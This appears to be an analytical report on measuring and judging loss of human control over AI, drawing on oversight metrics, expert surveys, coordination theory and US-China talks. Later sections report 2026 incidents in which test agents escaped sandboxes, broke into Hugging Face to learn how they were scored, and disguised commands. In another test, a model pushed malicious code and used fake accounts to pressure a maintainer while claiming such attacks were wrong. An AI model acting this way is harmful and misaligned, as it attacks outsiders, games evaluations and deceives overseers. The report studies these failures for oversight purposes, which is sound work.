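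Bodkin and colleagues object that many of these measures reveal problems late and that none has a threshold at which a company should stop. Their own data come from code that developers of public AI projects submitted for review. By June 2026, human comments per line had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for submissions with detectable AI use and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%.

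Fewer comments per line may mean that people are paying less attention, or that the code needs fewer corrections. Reviewers could also be writing as many comments as before, spread over much more code. The gap would then have grown because more oversight was needed, and the same effort from reviewers wouldn't close it. The private code of leading AI companies may show a different pattern.

To test understanding more directly, Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors question researchers, who must answer without AI, about work they have approved. If nobody responsible could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it. Auditors would need to check only a sample. If researchers failed to understand a quarter of their projects, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, a 99% chance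 would require 90 audits. Nobody has yet tried these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods such as debate in production.

### Evidence that AI systems would resist

How much oversight people need depends partly on whether AI systems will work against it. The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* examines 19 studies of eight properties that could help AI systems escape control. Three reviewers rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to, covered all of that property, and had results that would apply outside the laboratory.

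| Property | Judgment |
|---|---|
| Acting autonomously towards goals | Weakly plausible |
| Learning a different goal from the intended one | Weakly plausible |
| Persuading people | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible |
| Resisting shutdown | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Copying itself without help | Speculative |
| Awareness of its own situation | Weakly implausible |

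The review summarises the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", which is a judgment about the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. A danger could be very likely even if the evidence for it is weak. The reviewers don't calculate an overall risk from the eight properties because nobody knows how they combine.

The judgments depend on how strict the reviewers are. Under stricter scoring, most of the properties become speculative, but strategic deception remains weakly plausible because more studies support it. A model's awareness of its own situation ranges from highly implausible under strict scoring to weakly plausible under generous scoring. This awareness is hard to judge, partly because a model that seems to recognise a test may only have seen the questions in its training data.

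The reviewers rated none of the studies highly for applying outside the laboratory. This may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI can escape could let one escape. The reviewers also favoured influential studies, which probably over-represents striking positive results. In the other direction, the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out today's models and the incidents of 2026.

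It is also hard to make tests that keep up with AI's abilities. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the testing organisation METR found Claude Mythos Preview able to work for at least 16 hours, close to the most METR could measure without new tasks. METR has since introduced harder tasks.

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described early signs of abilities relevant to loss of control, but below the level that would enable it. By August, Casper and Mindermann pointed to AI systems using limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. They described this as evidence about particular abilities, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

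### A controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent

With evidence this incomplete, experts disagree widely. Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of belief. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that the risk of catastrophe is overstated. Others see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

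Overall, 35% agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, and 51% expected drives towards self-preservation and control to emerge. The answers differed by profession, on a scale from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
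| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The groups nearly agree about whether AI systems will want to preserve themselves. They disagree much more about whether people could still switch the systems off, which is a question about feasibility. Their views about what AI systems will want therefore don't fully explain the disagreement.

Field also found that the least worried experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, but people who already worry are also more likely to study the subject. Only 10% of the people invited to take the survey responded, and about a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, so the averages for that group reflect very few people.

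A larger survey in 2023 asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered this version of the question. The mean is higher because some researchers gave much larger numbers. Those answers are now three years old and, like Kokotajlo's odds of a good future, depend partly on whether people will try.

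### Degrees of feasibility

The scalar test depends on the best available action, so an experiment with one method can only suggest a minimum chance of control. If the simulated escape were a perfect model of reality, its 9.4% would mean that people had at least a 9.4% chance of controlling such a system, though they might have had a better option.

The experiments also suggest that whether oversight is feasible depends on choices people can make. If a game favours neither side at equal ability, and added ability raises both sides' ratings equally, a single overseer 100 points behind its opponent wins 36% of the time. It wins 9% of the time at 400 points behind and 1% at 800. Developers affect this gap when they decide how far each new system should exceed the last one they could check. They can also choose tasks and designs that favour the overseer.

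This suggests that building an equally capable but controllable system is more feasible than controlling one that nobody designed for oversight, though the evidence is too artificial to estimate how much more. Kenton and colleagues' results also support this, since changing the training procedure kept a weaker judge useful for longer. But they tested a moderate gap in ability on problems with known answers, so their results don't establish that people could oversee AI far more capable than themselves.

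A good chance of success may also not be enough if people have to succeed repeatedly. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring the *half-life* of control, the time it takes for the chance of still having control to fall to one half. If people face one test of oversight each year and any failure is permanent, a 90% chance of passing each test gives a half-life of about 6.6 years, and a 99% chance gives about 69 years.

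## Whether humans could keep AI within their ability to oversee it

Nobody has to pass such tests every year if nobody builds AI beyond the oversight threshold. If people can't control AI past that threshold, staying below it was the only way to keep control, and the size of the loss depends on whether they could have stayed below it. Compared with keeping a simpler system, the benefits agency lost control of 60 decisions a day. But if every supplier had stopped supporting simpler systems for fear of falling behind its rivals, the agency couldn't have kept one. It then lost control of only the 5 decisions a day that it could have kept control of with a better effort on the new system.

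Any one company or government can choose not to build AI beyond the threshold, but none can make all the others do the same. Whether humans could have stayed below it therefore depends on whether "humans" means a single company or government, or all of them together.

### Whether a group can do what each member can

Judged by its chance of success if people try, a plan for everybody in the world who can touch their own nose to do so next Tuesday is more feasible than a football team scoring from a rehearsed move. If they all tried, they would almost certainly succeed. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, finds this comparison absurd. Billions of people have no idea that anyone wants them to do this, and they have no organisation through which to decide anything together.

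She therefore adds two conditions for a group action to be feasible. There must be some set of incentives that would make the members likely to do their parts, and each member must be able to know how to do the whole thing, or at least that their own part is needed. This knowledge can't come from the offer of the incentives itself. In one of her examples, two people sit in separate rooms, each with 1,000 numbered buttons, and can save a life only by pressing the same number. Each can press any button, but they have one chance in 1,000 of matching if they guess, whereas a telephone would let them agree on a number.

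In *Abilities and Obligations*, Collins thinks humanity does have the collective ability for everyone to touch their nose on Tuesday. If aliens threatened to destroy the planet unless we all did so, and everyone heard the message, nobody would doubt that we could. The message would also tell people what to do, though, which Stemplowska doesn't allow an incentive to do. For Collins, a group can produce an outcome if each member can do part of a pattern of behaviour that would robustly secure it. "Robustly" rules out flukes, so fifty random philosophers who can each throw a dart towards the bull's eye don't have the ability to all hit it.

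On this account a group can have abilities without being able to decide anything, as when buyers and sellers of milk together standardise its price. But Collins argues that only something that can make decisions can have obligations. Humanity can't make decisions, so it may be able to stop global warming without being obliged to. With AI, too, humanity could have been able to stay below the threshold without being obliged to. That ability is enough for measuring a loss against the feasible counterfactual, but anyone who wants to assign blame has to look for a government, a company or a person.

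Companies working on advanced AI are in a better position than the nose-touchers. They know who their main rivals are, they follow one another's releases, and they know what stopping would involve. They may not know exactly where the threshold is, but they could agree to stop well short of it.

A group's situation may be too dangerous for any of its members to act. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, asks whether the German military could have overthrown Hitler. It had the weapons, the training and access to him. But a soldier who began planning a coup would soon have confided in an informer and been killed. She concludes that the soldiers couldn't, for practical purposes, do their parts, so the military probably lacked the ability. (Some officers did try in July 1944, and the regime executed many of them.) An AI company that stops may lose customers, staff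 and investors. Those losses are serious, but they aren't much like the death a German soldier risked.

Lawford-Smith also considers four furniture removers who drop a piano on a child and can lift it off only if all four help. Each ought to lift his share unless he reasonably believes that another won't, in which case lifting would be useless. If all four reasonably expect the others to run away, none of them is to blame for not lifting, although their company is. They should still try to persuade each other to lift.

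If staying below the threshold takes joint effort, like lifting the piano, a company that reasonably expects its rivals to carry on is excused from stopping but not from seeking an agreement. But each company's restraint may do some good by itself. Lawford-Smith thinks that if every push at the piano eases the child's pain a little, each person should push whatever the others do. Similarly, one company's delay might not keep the world below the threshold, but it could give overseers a few more months to improve their tools, provided its rivals don't speed up to fill the gap.

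Unlike the four removers, who belong to one firm, the world's AI companies have no shared way of making decisions. They could set one up, but that would also require cooperation, and each company might wait until it expected the others to join. Governments can get around this problem because they already exist and can bind every company in their territory, but they would then have to coordinate with each other.

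### Three ways of escaping competition

Competition between governments might make this impossible. AI that nobody can oversee, built because each builder feared the others, could lead to an evolutionary future, one that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi argues that it is hard to see how the world could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of the following:

- *World government*: an authority with a monopoly on legitimate force could ban practices that give their users an advantage but that people don't want.
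- *Strong multilateral coordination*: independent powers could agree on a ban and keep to it.
- *Strong defensive advantage*: if defending is much easier than attacking, a society can give up a competitive practice and survive. Some foragers on remote islands escaped competition from farmers for as long as ships couldn't reach them.

Let *G*, *C* and *D* stand for these conditions, in that order. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, then

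*P*(evolutionary future) ≥ *P*(no *G*) × *P*(no *C* | no *G*) × *P*(no *D* | no *G* and no *C*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 90% chance of no world government. Without one, there is a 60% chance that coordination fails, and if it does, an 80% chance that defence has no strong advantage. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 43%. It could be higher, because a world government might exist and do nothing to prevent it. If there is also a 10% chance that humans go extinct or uncontrolled AI seizes power first, Assadi would multiply by 0.9, which gives about 39%.

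Assadi wants to show how confident someone must be to dismiss the possibility, and he doesn't defend any particular figures. If each condition has an even chance of holding when the ones before it fail, the bound is still 12.5%. To bring it below 1%, someone would have to consider each condition about 79% likely, or be 99% sure of one of them. This is a fair point, but it depends on competition always winning when all three conditions are missing. If competition sometimes led where people wanted, the true probability could be lower than the bound.

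A similar calculation for the oversight threshold would need different figures. Assadi is writing about the very long run, while people may have only a few years to decide how capable they let AI become. A world government is very unlikely to form in that time. Nobody has shown that defenders would have a strong enough advantage to keep a country using only AI it could oversee safe from one using AI it couldn't. If we put the chance of no world government at 99%, and of no such defensive advantage at 95%, the bound is about 0.94 times the chance that coordination fails, so it depends almost entirely on coordination. The adjustment for uncontrolled AI seizing power also makes no sense here, because that is one of the outcomes people would be trying to avoid.

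Coordination can work without any authority above the parties. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered fishing spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved to the next spot every day. The fishers enforced the system themselves, which was presumably easier because anyone could see a boat in the wrong spot.

Assadi identifies two obstacles to agreements between states that remain even if everyone is rational. One is private information. The United States might find it hard to prove that it could strike back after a nuclear attack without revealing how an enemy could prevent this. A laboratory might also struggle to prove that its model was below the threshold without revealing how it built the model. The other is commitment, since no court can force a powerful state to keep a promise. Jon Hovi and others have suggested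 that countries joining an environmental treaty should deposit large sums in advance and lose them if they break it. The same could work for AI, but the deposit would have to exceed whatever a country expected to gain by cheating.

### What governments have restrained before

The Baruch Plan is the best-known attempt to restrain a dangerous technology before a race began in earnest. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all nuclear activity that could threaten world security. The authority would carry out inspections, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

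The two governments lacked goodwill, but they also faced a commitment problem, since whichever moved first would have had to trust the other to follow. It is hard to know how much more would have been possible if both had wanted an agreement, because distrust was part of why they didn't.

Later efforts did better. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries develop civilian nuclear power, and withholds help from those it finds to be seeking weapons in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Assadi also mentions the successful campaign to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and the similar rules that very different countries have on human cloning.

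There are bad precedents too. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme despite having joined it.

These cases differ in how much a country could gain by ignoring the limits. Industry found substitutes for CFCs, and human cloning has no military use. Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison to AI because they offer a large military advantage. Governments managed to limit how many countries have them, but did not eliminate them. AI adds a commercial motive. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes companies hoping to capture a significant part of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating work, and governments that see a potential military revolution.

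A bomb doesn't act against its owner, but Aguirre argues that AI beyond human control would take power from whoever built it, so nobody would win the race to build it. If governments believed this, they would have much less reason to race, and restraint would be in each country's own interest. The argument is weaker for AI that is only just within human control, because each improvement brings a real advantage and nobody is sure how many more are safe. Two governments that both want to keep control could still lose it by repeatedly trying to get one step ahead of each other.

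### Proposals to stop in time

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, so some of the people who know AI best want restraint. But most of the signatories don't run the companies or governments that would have to exercise it.

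Aguirre had already set out how governments might do this. They would track how much computing power goes into training and running large AI systems, and set hard legal caps on both. Security features built into the chips, like those in modern phones, would help enforce the caps. Developers would be strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and could reduce their liability by building more limited ones. He thinks AI tools without this combination could still transform medicine and science.

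He considers the plan practical because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Restraint is more likely to hold when fewer companies have to exercise it. Suppose ten companies could each cross the threshold, and each has a 90% chance of refraining in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten refrain is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. With three companies it is 73%. A few chip makers could limit what hundreds of developers can build, so governments would have far fewer parties to watch.

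Governments would need to revise the caps regularly. If researchers learn to get the same ability from less computing power, a cap that kept AI below the threshold one year might not do so the next. Better oversight tools would allow a higher cap. Governments would also have to deal with the chips that companies already own.

Verification can fail in ways that experts miss. Assadi describes the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, which asked programmers to hide a deliberate flaw in code that would look correct to expert judges. In the contest's scenario, two countries check each other's nuclear warheads before dismantling them. To protect military secrets, they use a program that outputs only yes or no. The winner's program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could have taken credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons. Counting chips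 is probably easier than checking what a program does, which is one advantage of basing an agreement on hardware.

A limit on AI also gives power to whoever sets it. They could use that power to favour their own companies or spy on opponents, and a world government strong enough to enforce the limit everywhere might be hard to remove. Assadi accepts that attempts to stop competition from shaping the future may create serious risks of their own. People could use such a limit to keep control of AI systems and still lose some control over outcomes.

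### The talks between the United States and China

Aguirre identifies political and social will as what is missing. The two most important governments discussed AI in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited the White House. Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). By the end of the visit, they had agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. A separate dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, was to take place by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue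 amid AI tensions* (2026).

When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi repeated his call for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then said in an interview that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The US government had tightened China's access to advanced chips a few days earlier.

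These talks are some evidence that governments can coordinate. The incident channel is a bit like the telephone in Stemplowska's example, and if governments can agree on one rule about AI, they might agree on others. Even the chip restrictions show that a government can control who gets the hardware, which Aguirre's plan requires. But the United States is using that control to stay ahead of China, and Bessent's remark suggests that he doesn't expect a country with weaker AI to be safe.

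Neither agreement limits how capable AI becomes. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military agreement will work. A general could approve every strike without being able to tell whether the AI system's advice was good. Both governments could therefore fully keep their promise on military AI and still build AI well beyond humans' ability to oversee it.

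### Unwillingness and the passage of time

Suppose the two governments could together enforce a limit on AI, but neither wants to. Whether humans could have stayed below the threshold then depends on how we treat their unwillingness. By Stemplowska's test, people are unwilling rather than unable if some conceivable incentive would get them to act, even one that nobody could offer, such as immortality. She also distinguishes difficult acts, such as taking a friend from Oxford to Heathrow by bicycle, from acts that are easy but unpleasant, such as kissing a frog. For a single company, not building a more powerful model is more like the second kind.

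Some developers believe that stopping would be wrong because less careful rivals would take the lead. Stemplowska doesn't think that refusing to do something on moral grounds makes it infeasible. On this view, a developer is able to stop if it would respond to incentives to stop once it no longer thought stopping was wrong, though it may still be right to continue.

Lawford-Smith ignores an agent's own unwillingness when judging what it could do, but counts everyone else's. On this view, the answer depends on which agent we ask about. China's unwillingness constrains what the United States could do alone, and vice versa, but neither's unwillingness counts when we ask what the two governments could do together. So each can truthfully say that it couldn't have kept the world below the threshold, even if together they could have. In either case, governments that wanted an agreement would still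 need a way to prove they were complying with it.

Whether humans could limit AI also depends on the date considered. Lawford-Smith points out in *Understanding Political Feasibility* that someone a few hundred years ago might have asked whether emancipation was feasible, and we now know that it was. Its success doesn't tell us how likely it was from any particular starting point. Collins treats ability as a matter of degree, and East Germans may have been more able to bring down the Berlin Wall in 1989 than in 1969. The ability to limit AI could be falling. Ten years ago, fewer companies were involved and they had much less money at stake, but few people saw any reason for a limit. Evidence of danger grows each year, but so does the number of businesses and armies that depend on AI.

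The next table uses invented figures to show how these changes could combine, on the assumption that nobody stays below the threshold without a serious joint attempt.

| Year in which the attempt would start | Chance of success if all the necessary parties try | Chance that they all try | Chance of staying below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 80% | 2% | 1.6% |
| 2026 | 50% | 10% | 5% |
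| 2031 | 10% | 40% | 4% |

The second column applies if we ignore lack of will. Stemplowska provisionally requires at least a 50% chance of success, so by that standard restraint is feasible from 2016, just about feasible from 2026, and not feasible from 2031. The last column applies if we treat lack of will as a constraint, and there restraint is very unlikely at every date. On that view, humans never had much chance of staying below the threshold, so they lost little by crossing it that they could realistically have kept.

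The last two columns can also be misleading about progress. Between 2026 and 2031, governments in this example become four times as likely to try, and the overall chance of success hardly changes, but their chance of success if they try falls by four fifths.

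## What each baseline says about incidents in 2026

Because there is no agreed limit on how capable AI becomes, the organisations that build and test it are mostly responsible for keeping control of it. In July 2026, AI agents being tested at two of these organisations acted against outsiders on the real internet. People stopped the agents in both cases, so the incidents probably count as deviations, the lowest of Stix and colleagues' grades. How much control people lost, and whether they could have kept it, depends on the baseline.

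### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It gave each agent a program to attack and ran the agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, to keep it away from the internet and from other agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents still found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

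Nobody told the agents to do this, and many recognised that it was outside their task. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among these.

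Before the incident, OpenAI relied on sandboxes, restrictions on network traffic and general security monitoring. It left out many of the safeguards that its public products have because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It also had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It was already using these on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests.

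Staff had several warnings, which OpenAI lists in its technical report.

| Date | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board, and some agents had reached the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn how much this mattered |
| June 27 | Agents in a test were probing the network and using a shared service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
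| July 5 | Someone or something had taken over the shared service | Staff took it offline, blocked the known flaws and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual activity involving the service's credentials | Staff stopped the tests and, a day later, made the connection to Hugging Face |

The agents were back on the internet by July 8 and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, three days before OpenAI noticed anything. OpenAI had shut down all known work with the main model's family by July 23, then found one more version and shut that down on July 29. It regained control of its agents, but it could not undo everything they had done, such as downloading private code and copying some private data into a public dataset.

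*Full control.* Aguirre's five properties are more informative here than a single score. OpenAI could probably have shut the tests down at any time, but for 11 days it didn't know it needed to. The agents also ignored the boundaries OpenAI had set. The records were not fully reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised some of its commands as different ones, though only on a small scale.

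Compared with the past, Hugging Face plainly lost control of some of its own servers between July 11 and July 13. How much control OpenAI lost depends on which earlier date is used. It had less control of its agents in mid-July than in early May, before any of them had reached the internet. The fall was smaller from the end of June, when agents had already taken over the shared service. OpenAI may now have more control than it had before the incident, because it requires reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which a model this capable uses tools.

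In the default counterfactual, OpenAI does not resume testing on July 7, and the agents do not break into Hugging Face that week. But the model would have been just as persistent, and many of the tasks would still have been impossible, so a later test might have ended the same way. The decision to resume therefore explains nearly all of the loss in July but perhaps less of the loss over the whole year.

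*Feasible counterfactual.* OpenAI could have stopped the test on June 27, or waited in July until it understood the message board. It could also have turned on its reasoning monitors. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim is about the monitors it had in late August, which may have been better than those available in early July. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on June 27 staff had an alert and let the test continue.

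OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this kind of test can fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. This finding is less useful for this comparison because adding them would have partly defeated the purpose of measuring what the models could do without safeguards. Monitoring doesn't have this drawback, since staff can watch a model without restricting it. OpenAI could feasibly have kept most of the control it lost, and much of what it needed was already running elsewhere in the company.

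### A test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents the similar task of finding protected data on a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

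In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it concedes that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

AISI had given these agents internet access so they could download tools, which means they didn't escape from anything. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents' instructions didn't mention social engineering or tell them to leave outsiders alone. AISI had only general security monitoring, which raised an alarm on July 28, three days after the behaviour began. Staff then ended every run within an hour.

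AISI had less than full control because it could stop the agents quickly but couldn't count on them to stay within the task. Compared with the week before, it lost control for about three days and then regained it. If the event is the decision to allow internet access, the default counterfactual is unusually clear, because the agents could not have contacted the maintainer without that access.

AISI could also feasibly have done better, because it had the means to keep control. It says it was already using finer network controls in all its other evaluations. The hard part was noticing that its earlier decision was no longer a good one. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

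It is less clear whether better instructions would have prevented the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in every sample. But when they asked it directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope.

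They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which they find concerning. But this is a large improvement on attacking every time, and an instruction from the user at the start might have worked better than a note in a summary. A plain instruction would have been easy to give, so AISI could feasibly have reduced the risk this way, though not to zero.

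The gap between what models said and what they did is a problem for oversight more generally, because an overseer who relied on asking them would have been falsely reassured. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but it showed more awareness that someone might be testing its alignment, so it may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test.

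Mythos 5 often justified its attack by claiming, without good grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also use. Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Reasoning monitors were feasible in both July incidents, but they might have caught less than their owners hoped.

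AISI regained control of its test without removing the tendency that caused the incident. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this newer OpenAI model attacked outsiders more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. If testers can do that, they can still control what happens to outsiders even as their control of the model's choices weakens.

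### California's lawsuit and reasonable care

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. He calls the company a public nuisance and wants a court to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. Bonta has not yet proved these claims in court.

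OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it since the incident, including by publishing detailed reports and strengthening its safeguards.

The claims that Boone describes are public nuisance and deception. Negligence is a separate legal claim, but it shows most clearly how a court can turn feasibility into a practical question. In general, someone is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm and this failure causes the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, ruling on a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor, proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

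*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it makes sense to use the reduction in probability for *P*. Suppose, with invented figures, that monitoring a test costs $100,000 and reduces the chance of a $20 million break-in from 3% to 1%. The monitoring prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × $20 million, or $400,000, so a careful company would pay for it. If it cost $1 million, it would still be feasible, but omitting it would not be negligent by this formula. Reasonable care is therefore a lower baseline than the feasible counterfactual, because it doesn't require every feasible precaution.

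Foreseeability depends on what the company knew at the time. Courts usually ask whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not details such as the particular flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited, which nobody could have predicted. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, but by June 27 its own staff knew that agents in this test were communicating and probing the network. This makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that the attack was a complete surprise, though it doesn't prove that it should have expected an attack on another company.

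Bonta also called the break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Only the incidents that OpenAI knew about before the break-in would help show that it was foreseeable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. These support OpenAI's point that others have the same problem. But Anthropic didn't disclose the first three until July 30, so OpenAI could hardly have taken them as a warning in June.

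A company can be at fault even if every other company has the same problem. In 1932, Hand ruled on a case about two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm. Working radios would have let the tugs receive reports warning of the storm, but few tug owners supplied them at the time. Hand held the owner responsible anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Similarly, AI companies could all be running tests with too little monitoring. What other companies do is still some evidence of what is practical, especially if they have looked hard for something better and failed to find it.

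A court deciding on negligence would also ask whether the missing precaution would have made a difference. This question combines two baselines, because it asks what would have happened by default if the company had taken a feasible precaution and everything else had stayed the same. OpenAI's statement about its monitors suggests that monitoring might have made a difference if staff had responded to the alert. If the agents would have found another way through before anyone responded, the failure to monitor would be a lapse in care that didn't cause the break-in.

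### When inability is an excuse

A member of OpenAI's security team who knew nothing about the agents on July 11 couldn't have stopped the attack that day, so it would be unfair to say that she ought to have. This reasoning relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which philosophers usually trace to Immanuel Kant. It also means that nobody failed in a duty to control an AI system if controlling it was impossible for everyone.

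The principle is less helpful to people who caused their own inability. In 1955 Emil Decina, who knew he was prone to epileptic seizures, had one while driving in Buffalo, New York, lost control of the car, and killed four children. New York's highest court ruled that prosecutors could still charge him, because he had chosen to drive knowing that he might have a seizure.

This kind of blame requires that the person had a real alternative at the earlier time and some reason to expect the danger. A driver whose first seizure happens at the wheel has done nothing wrong. OpenAI clearly had an alternative, since it could have kept the tests paused after July 5. It is harder to establish what OpenAI had reason to expect, because different people there knew different things. The team that noticed the message board in May might not have had the power to stop a test in July, while the leaders who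 had that power didn't understand what the message board meant.

This might excuse each of these people, but it excuses the company less, because the company decided who had to report what to whom. OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident, and says it is writing clearer rules about who can stop a test.

The same reasoning applies to a developer who releases AI that nobody can control. If the developer had good reason to expect this and could have chosen not to build it, the inability to control the AI excuses only what happened after the release. If competitors would have built it anyway, control might have been lost without this developer, but the developer could still have refrained.

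### Losses without an incident

Both incidents had dates, alarms and victims. If people lose control gradually, there may never be an alarm, because no single day is much worse than the one before. AISI's decision about internet access is a small example. The decision stayed the same while models became more capable, so AISI's control weakened, and AISI found out only because one agent did something conspicuous.

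A less obvious example is that investigators relied on AI to examine the incidents. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts to examine, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for further incidents, using an automated first stage to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. An earlier search had missed a set of transcripts that included one of the four incidents.

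OpenAI now expects staff to pause a test if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It wants the most serious problems to eventually trigger a fully automatic shutdown, which makes sense when agents act much faster than people.

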